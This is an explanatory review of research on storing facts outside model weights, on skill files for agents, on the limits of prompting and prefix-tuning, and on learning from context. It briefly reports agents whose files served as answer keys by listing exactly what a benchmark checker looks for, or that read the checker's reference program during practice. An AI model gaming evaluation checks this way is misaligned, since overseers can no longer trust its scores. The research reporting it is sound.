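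Better training methods may not do much to increase the number of facts a model of a given size can hold. On general benchmarks, small recent models match much larger old ones, and by one estimate the ability developers get from each parameter doubles every three and a half months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested whether factual knowledge follows the same trend, using 1,400 questions whose answers cannot be worked out from other knowledge, such as the founding year of a minor museum. If it did, accuracy on these questions at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by about 0.1 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero.

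Li concludes that developers have found ways to fit skills into fewer parameters, but not facts. This agrees with Roberts and colleagues' finding that question answering favours larger models than code does. If Li is right, the case for storing facts outside the weights gets stronger over time, because facts will take up a growing share of the parameters a small model needs. But Li chose the questions so that nothing in them could be compressed. Facts that partly follow from others may well take fewer parameters to store than they used to.

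### A proof that lookup escapes the limit

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of parameters a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts it memorises, but not to the number it looks up.

The first half is a counting argument. Suppose a model has P parameters and each can take 2^b different values. Then there are at most 2^(bP) different models of that design. Now consider all the ways of filling in a database of N people. If an attribute such as birthplace has V possible values, there are V^N ways to fill in that column, and multiplying over the columns gives the number of possible databases. A model with no store answers from one fixed set of weights, so each database needs its own model. There must be at least as many models as databases, and taking logarithms gives:

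P ≥ (N ÷ b) × (the sum of log₂ V over all attributes)

In the team's own experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100), which together come to about 31 bits. At 2 useful bits per parameter, a model needs at least 16 parameters per person, or 4 per fact. The small models they trained needed about 8 parameters per fact to reach 95% recall.

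The second half describes a model that can use a store. The model has to recognise which attribute a question is about, begin the query for that attribute, copy the name from the question, and then copy the returned value into an answer. Houliston and colleagues show how to build these operations from at most eight layers of a standard language model. The number of parameters depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people in the database, so the same weights can answer questions about a thousand people or a billion.

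This shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that the database always returns the right value for a well-formed query. In the experiments, training did find a similar model, but only when there were enough facts to learn from. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised them, because that was easier than learning to look them up, and did badly on a new database. Above that number, models learned the general form of a query, which then worked on databases they had never seen.

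The same team also taught new facts to already trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising up to 50,000 facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and the smaller models' scores fell most. Learning to look the facts up left the scores almost unchanged. So storing more facts in the weights can reduce a model's general ability, at least when the facts are added after its original training.

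### Adding a store to a finished model

Training an LMLM from scratch is expensive, and most developers start from an existing model. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tune finished models (train them a little further) to query an existing knowledge base. They used Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and two knowledge bases, one general and one biomedical. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from the general knowledge base, with the queries included. The amount the model has to learn grows with the number of relations, such as "population" or "author", as in the proof by Houliston and colleagues, and the general knowledge base has only 99 relations.

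Masking works differently here, because a finished model has already memorised a lot. KARLA's training discourages the model from learning the new values but doesn't remove the old ones. It also teaches the model to fall back on its memory, by making one practice lookup in ten fail. When every lookup failed, the smallest model's perplexity on the test passages rose from 7.1 to 9.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The largest model's perplexity rose only from 5.1 to 6.1, probably because it remembered more.

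Crespin and colleagues report that the models follow the knowledge base even when it contradicts what is stored in their weights. That is enough for a company that wants an assistant to give this year's prices. It doesn't help someone who wants to remove a fact from the model, because the old fact is still in the weights and the model falls back on them whenever the knowledge base has no answer.

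### Deleting a fact

Both Cornell papers test deletion from the store on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The researchers put the authors' details in the store, fine-tuned the model on the annotated questions, then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. They compared the result with a model that had never seen those authors.

A statistical test detected no difference between the two models' answers about the deleted authors. The model's answers to other questions were as good as before, and deletion needed no further training. The researchers also tried negative preference optimisation, a leading method that changes the weights to make a model forget. It damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors too.

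TOFU is an easy test of deletion, though, because its invented authors appear nowhere else in the training text, so the store has the only copy of the facts about them. A real person may appear in thousands of documents. Co-LMLM's store has an item for every marked mention, so its owner would have to find all of that person's items to delete them. The owner could not delete mentions that the annotators missed, because those went into the weights.

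A model can also infer a deleted fact from other facts. In one experiment, Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation. Models then needed fewer parameters to memorise everyone's details, because they could work out some of them from the surname. A model that can do this can also make a good guess at a deleted record.

### The skills that stay behind

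LMLMs have to keep their skills in their weights, so they can be used to test whether models retain those skills when facts are moved out. Feldman and colleagues used five multiple-choice tests of common sense, everyday situations and easy science. The LMLM trained on web pages averaged 55.1, compared with 55.0 for its standard counterpart. The 135-million-parameter LMLM averaged 38.5, compared with 38.4 for its counterpart. The 360-million-parameter LMLM trained only on Wikipedia did slightly worse than its counterpart, averaging 40.6 compared with 41.8.

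Guessing would score 30.7, and the models trained only on Wikipedia scored little above that, so they had little ability to lose. The team left out tests on which models this small score near chance, and this excluded most tests of harder skills. The results make it likely that a model can learn basic English without memorising the encyclopedia. They don't show whether a larger model could learn medicine or engineering without memorising much of what doctors and engineers know, or how well a model answers hard expert questions when it has to look up the facts.

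These experiments also don't show that skills cannot be moved, because the annotators never tried to move them. Under Co-LMLM's instructions, annotators mark information that someone would plausibly type a search query to find. They leave out anything an educated adult would know, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, and anything that follows from a person's job, such as a firefighter putting out a fire. In a sample passage from a linear algebra textbook, they mark only the name of a related field, functional analysis, and leave the mathematics in the training text for the model to learn.

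But the annotators move out specific knowledge rather than all facts, so the division is not quite between facts and procedures. Under their instructions, they mark a short description of what a named email protocol does but leave common facts in the weights. Specific knowledge was also the easiest kind to remove in the Goodfire experiment. Different instructions would move out different knowledge, and nobody has yet established how much could be moved before the model's general abilities suffered.

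An LMLM depends more than an ordinary model does on the skill of looking things up at the right time. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, the 135-million-parameter model's score on T-REx rose by 9.3 points, from 40.5 to 49.8. The larger model trained on web pages gained 6.4 points on TriviaQA. Without forcing, these models had failed to consult the store at the right moment. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, one of them looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. Forcing a lookup every time is a crude remedy, though, because on PopQA it corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

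Requesting the right fact is even harder. Of 45 wrong answers the team examined on PopQA, 32 came from a lookup that returned the wrong thing, 12 from a missing lookup, and only one from misusing a fact the model had found. Some of the 32 came from ambiguous questions, such as one about *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books. The form of the request also made a large difference. A version of the model trained on the same annotated text, but which wrote its requests as ordinary questions, scored 7.5 on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 21.7 for the version that searched with its internal state.

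The weights produce both that internal state and the lists of numbers that index the store. A person can read, correct or delete the phrases in the store, but the index works only with the model that made it. If developers train that model further, its internal states will shift and may no longer match the index. Feldman and colleagues leave the problem of keeping them matched to later work.

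## Can a skill be written down and handed to a model?

Co-LMLM's annotators moved names and dates into a store and left methods in the training text. Skill files instead hold procedures, written in plain text that any model can read. They can show how far instructions make up for a skill that a model lacks, but not what a model would be like without procedures of its own, because using a skill file doesn't require training the model or removing anything from its weights.

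### What a skill file contains

The AI company Anthropic introduced skill files in October 2025. A skill file is a folder whose main document, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder may also contain scripts (short programs that the agent can run), templates, reference documents and worked examples.

An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. At the start of a session, the software shows the model only the name and description of each available skill. If a description seems to fit the task, the model opens that skill's instructions. It opens the skill's other files only if it needs them. This keeps the context short even when many skills are available.

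Agents may not read a good procedure if its description is poor. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a file that correctly explained how to produce a plan in the notation a planning program accepts. Agents ignored the file, wrote plans by hand in the wrong notation and failed every time. The researchers' system then rewrote only the description, to name the task and the error to avoid. In the next five attempts, agents opened the file and passed every time.

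*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million published skills. Of those the team could download, 60% were a single document, and the median set of instructions was about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages. Most published skills are therefore short written advice.

### How much the files help

The team's test of whether such files work is also called SkillsBench. It has 87 tasks across eight fields. The tasks include finding flood-prone sites in river records and building pivot tables in a spreadsheet, and most would take a specialist more than an hour. A program checks each result, and an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement.

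Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software. Each combination attempted every task three times with skill files written by people and three times without. The task instructions never mentioned the files, so the agent had to find them itself. To stop the files from serving as answer keys, the team required contributors to write them independently of the tasks and rejected any that contained a task's filenames, special constants or expected outputs.

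The average pass rate was 33.9% without the files and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gains also varied by field:

| Field | Tasks | Without files (%) | With files (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0 | 70.8 | +28.8 | 50 |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3 | 47.4 | +24.1 | 31 |
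| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5 | 48.4 | +18.9 | 27 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9 | 39.6 | +15.7 | 21 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1 | 33.3 | +14.2 | 18 |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5 | 53.0 | +12.6 | 21 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6 | 49.2 | +11.6 | 19 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7 | 55.4 | +9.7 | 18 |

Normalised gain is the share of the remaining failures that the files eliminate:

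normalised gain = (pass rate with files − pass rate without) ÷ (100 − pass rate without)

- Natural science: 28.8 ÷ (100 − 42.0) = 28.8 ÷ 58.0, or about 50%
- Software engineering: 11.6 ÷ (100 − 37.6) = 11.6 ÷ 62.4, or about 19%

The files closed half of the remaining gap in natural science and about a fifth of it in software engineering. Agents gained more points in finance than in software engineering, but closed slightly less of the gap in finance because they started much further behind.

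Li and colleagues suggest that files help most where training text contains few examples of the procedures, as in scientific signal processing, and least where it contains many, as in software and mathematics. That is plausible, but they didn't measure what the training text covers. Agents also weren't especially weak in natural science without files, since they passed more tasks there than in software engineering. Each field had only 5 to 16 tasks, so a few unusual ones could change the order of the table.

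### What the agents were missing

In the flood task, agents without the skill file passed 1.9% of the time. They tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. The skill file named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, Log-Pearson Type III, and showed which functions to call. With the file, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

These agents could already write statistical code, but they didn't know which method to use. That choice can be stated in a sentence and is close to being a fact about how the Survey works. Results on another task, involving hedge funds' filings to the US financial regulator, rose from 0% to 68.5% when the agents had a file explaining where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare them. This fits Pavese's account, in which instructions are enough for a reader who can already carry out each step.

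On that account, weaker models should benefit less, but the results fit this prediction only loosely. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest score without files, gained the least, rising from 16.0% to 20.1%. MiniMax M2.7 started almost as low, at 18.1%, but gained 16.8 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 41.1% and gained only 7.1. The agent software also matters. With the same files, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of attempts in Anthropic's own software and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

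Tasks with short or medium-length files gained 19 to 22 points, while the five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents scored up to 7.4 points lower with the files than without them. In some cases agents used a more complicated method than the task needed, and in others they followed the file instead of a simpler approach that would have worked.

The gain also can't all be credited to written instructions, because some files include scripts. On one task, replaying requests to a language model's cache, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4% with a file that supplied a working script and suitable settings. An agent that runs such a script is more like a person using a calculator than one following the half page on multiplication. Li and colleagues did not test the files with the scripts removed, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the text.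 They also didn't compare the files with other text of the same length, and some of the gain might come simply from having more relevant material in the context.

The average of 16.6 points is probably higher than a typical user would see, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and the team chose files from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's files averaged 10.1 on its own quality scale of 0 to 12, compared with 6.2 for published files in general.

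### Files that agents write for themselves

A model might have encoded a procedure but fail to use it, just as the models in the Google study failed to recall facts they had encoded. If so, writing the procedure down before starting could help. Li and colleagues tried this with three combinations of model and software. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote skill files for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those files.

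Scores were lower than with no files, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Files written by people had raised the same three models' scores by 18 to 25 points.

The team examined a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the second agent never opened or mentioned the files. With Claude, both sessions shared one working environment, and on one task writing the files used up the run before the second agent had produced anything. Some files contained errors stated as fact. In one, the first agent wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script that converted them, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the check on that task to accept millimetres as well. In the clearest success, the file worked as an answer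 key because the first agent had listed the exact items the checking program would look for.

This explanation is incomplete. An unread file should leave the pass rate unchanged, but the rate fell by 11 points. The team also chose the runs because their results were extreme. The experiment is better evidence that asking an agent to write its own instructions is unhelpful in practice than that models can't put procedures into words.

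### Files improved through practice

Agents do much better if they can try a task before writing about it. In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang and colleagues had agents attempt a practice task several times, compare the successes with the failures and revise the file accordingly. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *Skill∞*. Their agent could revise each file up to four times, and a separate agent reviewed each revision. The revising agent followed a procedure stored as a skill file, which the researchers had improved beforehand by the same process.

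They tested the finished files on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

| Source of the skill file | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No file | 45.5 |
| The agent, without practice | 42.9 |
| Anthropic's automated file-writing guide | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5 |
| People | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ | 60.7 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 33.9% and 50.5% above, because they come from a single newer model, a smaller set of tasks and a different scoring rule. In this table, files the agent wrote without practice again did worse than no file, though only by 2.6 points. Tao and colleagues also found that Skill∞ files beat human-written ones by 5.3 points with an older model and by 3.6 with different agent software.

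The improved files' lead over human files varies by field. Human files did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). In cybersecurity, the improved files were no better than having no file. In mathematics, the improved files scored 92% and the human ones 40%, but on only five tasks. Without those five, the overall lead falls from 4.3 points to about 1.3 on the remaining 78 tasks.

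The improved files also had an advantage over the human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues made each practice task by varying a test task, changing the data but keeping the same structure and form of output. The agent revising the file could read the practice task's tests and reference solution. The human writers didn't have these materials and wrote for a general class of problems.

One of the Skill∞ files shows how much this preview helped. The task was to export the parts of a three-dimensional scene, singly and in groups. During practice, all 60 single parts passed, but the groups failed. The agent read the program that had generated the correct answers and saw that each part belonged to the nearest named group above it and that positions had to be relative to the whole scene. It wrote these rules into the file and added a script. Agents failed every test attempt with the original file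 and passed all five with the new one. The rules carried over to new data, but a person would have needed the same reference program to know which convention the checker used.

Skill∞ shows that an agent can turn the results of practice into a text, with scripts, that helps another agent which never practised. It doesn't establish that models write better instructions than people do. In Anderson's account, practice turns stated rules into a skill that a person may no longer be able to state, whereas in Skill∞ practice produced written instructions and left the weights unchanged.

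Lessons written this way can also be too narrow. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the agent practised on a medical intake form and wrote a rule to fill in only the fields mentioned in the description. That was right for the medical form, but the test was a small-claims court form, on which some "no" boxes need ticking even when the description doesn't mention the subject. Agents with the file passed 43 of the 47 checks but failed all five attempts because of that rule.

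### Stating the rules behind experts' decisions

These experiments started from published advice or from trial and error. Another source is the behaviour of experts who can't fully explain what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing collection of online conversations in which a pupil in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each conversation comes with the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert would have given.

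Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced an eight-step guide, which included acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement.

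In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes. It also rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the model's guide scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the experts' guide, and 0.68 higher than the experts' own replies.

In the second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies after reading one of several guides or none. The researchers compared their scores for usefulness and caring with those of experts:

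- With no guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts.
- With the experts' guide, they scored 0.43 below.
- With the model's guide, they scored 0.09 above, which is too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

The model's guide therefore helped novices more than the experts' guide did. But about four-fifths of that advantage was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not large enough to rule out chance in either experiment. The first step in the model's guide is to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies by novices who had read it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' guide, encouragement is only one option in a long list.

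Tutors already know that praise helps, without needing a model to discover it. Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general advice from two university teaching websites on how to correct students. The overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from those for the model's guide, but the replies were less useful and, with one of the two sets of advice, more caring. The format of the experts' guide was probably a disadvantage too. Researchers had designed it as a scheme of decisions with menus of options, and a novice may find an instruction like "begin by acknowledging the effort" easier to follow.

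The scoring is another weakness. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (correlation 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The experiments also measured only whether a guide led to highly rated replies. An expert might produce the same replies by quite different reasoning, so the title claims more than the study tested.

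### How much was only unwritten?

At least some knowledge that looks tacit just hasn't been written down. The best evidence comes from 19 tasks that GPT-6 Luna never passed, either alone or with files written by people. With the files from Skill∞, it passed 30.5% of attempts. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the knowledge it had lacked on those tasks could be put in a file. A little of the improvement may be luck, since each earlier score of zero came from only five attempts.

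Tao and colleagues also varied how many revisions of the file the agent could write, using a subset of tasks where they already knew the process worked well. The pass rate was 12.5% with no file, 47.5% with one revision and 82.5% with eight. Someone who saw only the one-revision result might have concluded that much of the skill couldn't be written down.

The missing pieces in these examples are small and easy to state: a statistical distribution, a convention for grouping parts, a habit of praising effort first. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, which goes unsaid because nobody realises that a newcomer needs to hear it. None of the experiments gives a percentage for tacit knowledge in general, and SkillsBench couldn't, because its team chose only tasks that come with a working program that solves them and another that checks the answer. Someone has already written down a solution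 to every task, so when an agent fails with a file in hand, as happens in about half of attempts, the fault must lie in the file or in the agent's ability to use it. The benchmark excludes tasks for which nobody can write such a program, like judging whether a loaf is acceptable.

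## What does training give that reading cannot?

In the Skill∞ experiments, agents that had practised a task wrote notes that helped agents that had not. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel doubts that such notes can replace practice. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, and the teacher improves the instructions for the one after. Patel thinks no child would learn this way, however good the instructions became, yet he writes that users have no other way to teach language models.

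His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People become good at a job mainly by practising it, noticing what went wrong and making many small adjustments.
2. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so only text can carry lessons from one session to the next.
3. Text cannot carry most of what practice teaches.
4. Therefore, a model in use cannot improve at a job as an employee does.

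Patel spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors became very good at similar work by noticing many small things for themselves.

The third step is the weakest, because a model asked to tidy a transcript can already write English. A child learning the saxophone has to train her lips, breath and fingers, which is somatic knowledge in Collins's sense. The model is more like an experienced saxophonist reading notes on how a new bandleader wants a piece played, and the notes may well be enough.

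Patel's own experience also counts against this step. He concedes that models improve within a session. When he co-writes an essay, the model's first four paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them, its suggestions become good. The model learned from text, in this case his rewritten paragraphs. He loses this improvement when the session ends, or when the software shortens it to a summary that omits the reason for some earlier decision. This is a good reason not to rely on summaries, but a company could keep the whole session.

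A leaderboard published by the data company Snorkel AI is consistent with this interpretation. Its Continual Learning Bench gives systems sequences of related tasks and rewards them for improving with experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.196 when it learned directly from its context and 0.132 in a version with a notepad. GPT-5.4 scored 0.189 and 0.104 in the same two setups. The scores alone don't show why the notepad versions did worse.

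The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to the second step. He thinks people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and then updating their brains, and that developers could train a model in much the same way on feedback from its work. Models are worse than people at judging their own results and at learning from few examples, but he regards both as differences of degree. For Patel's podcast tasks, he expects simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results) to be enough. He accepts that training gives something useful and disputes only that it has to happen before a model goes to work.

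### What a prefix can't change

Mathematics also bears on what text can teach a model whose weights are fixed. Almost all language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, every token receives information from other tokens, and attention is the share that comes from each. The shares add up to 100% and depend on the model's weights.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines what happens to these shares when someone puts a prefix before the text. The prefix can be ordinary words or, in prefix-tuning, lists of numbers that developers find by training and insert at every layer without changing the model's weights. A trained prefix can reproduce the effect of any written prompt, though the reverse is not true, so any limit on trained prefixes also applies to written instructions.

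Suppose the token "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "knife" and 10% to "bowl". A prefix can attract some attention to itself. If it takes half, the other shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, but "salad" still gets twice as much as "knife". If the prefix takes a share a, then for every other token:

new attention = old attention × (1 − a)

The layer's output is a blend of the information gathered, so it changes in an equally restricted way:

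new output = a × v + (1 − a) × old output

Here v is a list of numbers that depends on the prefix but not on the user's text. The prefix shifts the output in a fixed direction, and the text affects only the size of the shift. A longer prefix can combine several directions. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, so it can rearrange attention in any way.

In one small experiment, a transformer with a single layer learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. To sort in descending order, it had to look for the largest digits first instead of the smallest. Fine-tuning all the weights achieved 85% accuracy on the new task, while prefix-tuning achieved 0%.

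Prefixes did much better at selecting among abilities that a model already had. Another small model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two) with nothing in the input to show which was wanted, so it picked each about a quarter of the time. With a suitable prefix, it did the chosen task 90–98% of the time. A prefix could even get a deeper model with the same training to combine two abilities, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% on a task that needed a new ability, replacing each number with the number of times it appears, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. In a four-layer model, an adapter (a small set of extra parameters attached to the model) trained on this counting task reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%.

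The restriction is strict only for the first layer. A prefix changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so it can alter attention in later layers, though less freely than fine-tuning can. The abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* originally called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than fine-tuning, but a revised version replaced "strictly" with "potentially". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention in large language models considerably, and that longer prefixes changed it more, yet they still performed badly. This makes fixed attention a doubtful explanation for prefix-tuning's poor results in practice, though it doesn't refute the mathematics, since attention drawn to the prefix is itself a change.

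### Why a prefix can also do anything

Four months later, the same researchers proved a result that sounds like the opposite. A prefix on a single attention head, one of the units that compute attention within a layer, can be enough to approximate any continuous function (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*).

The two results concern different models. In 2023 the team found tasks that no prefix could make an already trained model do. The later proof shows that someone could choose a model's weights so that, with the right prefix, it could do any task. Similarly, no sequence of key presses will make a pocket calculator play chess, but engineers can build a computer that runs any program typed into it. With the specially chosen weights, the attention among the user's tokens can stay the same for every task, because the prefix supplies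 everything that varies.

We can work out how much a prefix has to supply by counting. With a vocabulary of ten words, there are 10^10, or ten billion, tasks that turn one word into another, because each of the ten inputs has ten possible outputs. A one-word prompt can distinguish at most ten of these tasks, and a prompt of n words at most 10^n. So prompts need at least ten words to cover all the tasks, which is as long as the full table of answers. Petrov and colleagues fitted the table into a single prefix token, but only by making that token a list of ten numbers, one for each answer.

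Hsu and Lai (2026) took this furthest in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proving that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a very broad class of smooth functions if it has the right prompt, again made of numbers and not words. The prompted layer works like a classical statistical method that answers a query by averaging known examples, giving the nearest ones the most weight. In this mathematical sense, they write, "pretraining is optional", but doing without training requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in it, or a wider network.

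A prompt can be shorter if it states a method instead of listing answers. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt works like a program that the model runs. But the proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, and nobody has shown that ordinary training on text produces them.

A model trained on text is probably somewhere between these extremes. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a trained model as assigning probabilities, based on its training, to the tasks it might face, and a prompt as evidence that narrows the range. Evidence can make an unlikely task likely, but it can't raise a task's probability from zero. They conclude that prompting has some limits that only changing the weights can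 overcome.

### A language from one book

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model probably could not learn from reading to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentences in the context. The same year, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested almost exactly that with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea that hardly appears on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model gets a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences in both Kalamang and English.

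Tanzer's team used chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shares with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

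The prediction was too pessimistic, although the theorem behind it still holds. Translating a new language may require fewer new abilities than it seems to. A model that can look up a word, copy it and imitate the pattern of a similar sentence can already do most of what the task requires. It is hard to tell in advance whether a practical task requires a new pattern of attention or only a new combination of old ones.

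Almost all of the benefit of the grammar book came from its example sentences, each paired with an English translation, rather than from its explanations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), by Seth Aycock and colleagues, showed this by testing the two parts separately. In one case, the model with only the examples correctly produced "two" and "are", while the model with the whole book wrote "is". Individual translations varied, and in another case the explanations alone were enough to get "one hundred" right.

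This complicates Ryle's contrast between being told and practising. The model worked from examples. It got little from stated rules, and it didn't practise, since its weights never changed. A store meant to pass on a skill may therefore need many worked examples, because rules alone might help much less.

### Learning invented rules

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, is a wider test of whether models can learn something unfamiliar from the text in front of them and use it. Specialists wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some contexts are invented, such as the law of a fictional country. Others alter real material, or use specialist and recent documents that models are unlikely to have learned. The average input is about 10,400 tokens. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of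 the tasks.

Each context contains everything the tasks require, so the model doesn't need to search. This separates the ability to use a text from the ability to find it. Failures to find the right text caused most of the errors examined in Co-LMLM.

Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%:

| What the context supplies | GPT-5.1 (%) | Average of ten models (%) |
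|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as a fictional legal system | 25.3 | 18 |
| Rules, such as those of a new game or programming language | 23.7 | 17 |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 23.8 | 19 |
| Data or a simulation whose rules the model must work out | 18.1 | 12 |

The third row isn't well below the first, as it should be if procedures were harder than facts to pick up from text. Models had more trouble when they had to infer rules that nobody had written down. On these tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data but only 16.8% of those based on observational records.

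The models' success seems to depend more on how much judgment a task requires than on its subject. All ten models solved over 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying provisions in legal or regulatory texts. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and deciding whose interests are at stake. Qwen 3 Max's solve rate was more than 25 percentage points lower on legal advice.

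The scores are low partly because a model fails a task if it misses any one requirement, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 25% of tasks. In one task, the model had to arrange an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and was told to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the compulsory request for airspace and the drone's number and destination, so it met two of the four requirements.

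The models failed to use information that was in their contexts. A separate study, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), traced 95.5% of the marking requirements it examined to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements, and found only 0.4% that could not be derived from the context. Twelve methods for helping models use a context gave limited gains over supplying all of it.

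The models also failed more often as the text got longer. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by over 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. More thinking raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

GPT-5.4 had the highest score reported by May 2026, at 27.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth of 36 models with 20.8%. Progress on this test had been slow, though newer models may do better.

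### When reading works better than training

CL-bench shows that models often read badly, but it does not show that they would have learned more by training on the same texts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared reading and training directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its context or through fine-tuning, then asked questions whose answers followed from that information but did not appear in it.

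One set of documents described fictional celebrities, stating for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The test reversed the order by asking who directed the film. With all the documents in its context, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it kept choosing names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence. Calderon and colleagues found that finished models also have trouble with reversed questions, but in a milder form.

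Reading also beat fine-tuning by smaller margins on reversed comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and beat it clearly on simple logical deductions. The team then built a richer world of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with nonsense words for everything. Reading was again better overall, but it gained almost nothing on questions about categories for which the documents gave only one fact. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because related facts in the documents pointed to the same answer.

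The team also tested a procedure, using invented "derivatoids", which transform a formula by rules that look like calculus but aren't. For example, 35^x becomes x^35, "sin" becomes "meep", and the derivatoid of a sum is a difference. The model saw worked examples but no rules, and then had to transform new formulas. With few examples, reading them worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples hardly improved the results from reading, but the fine-tuned model kept getting better.

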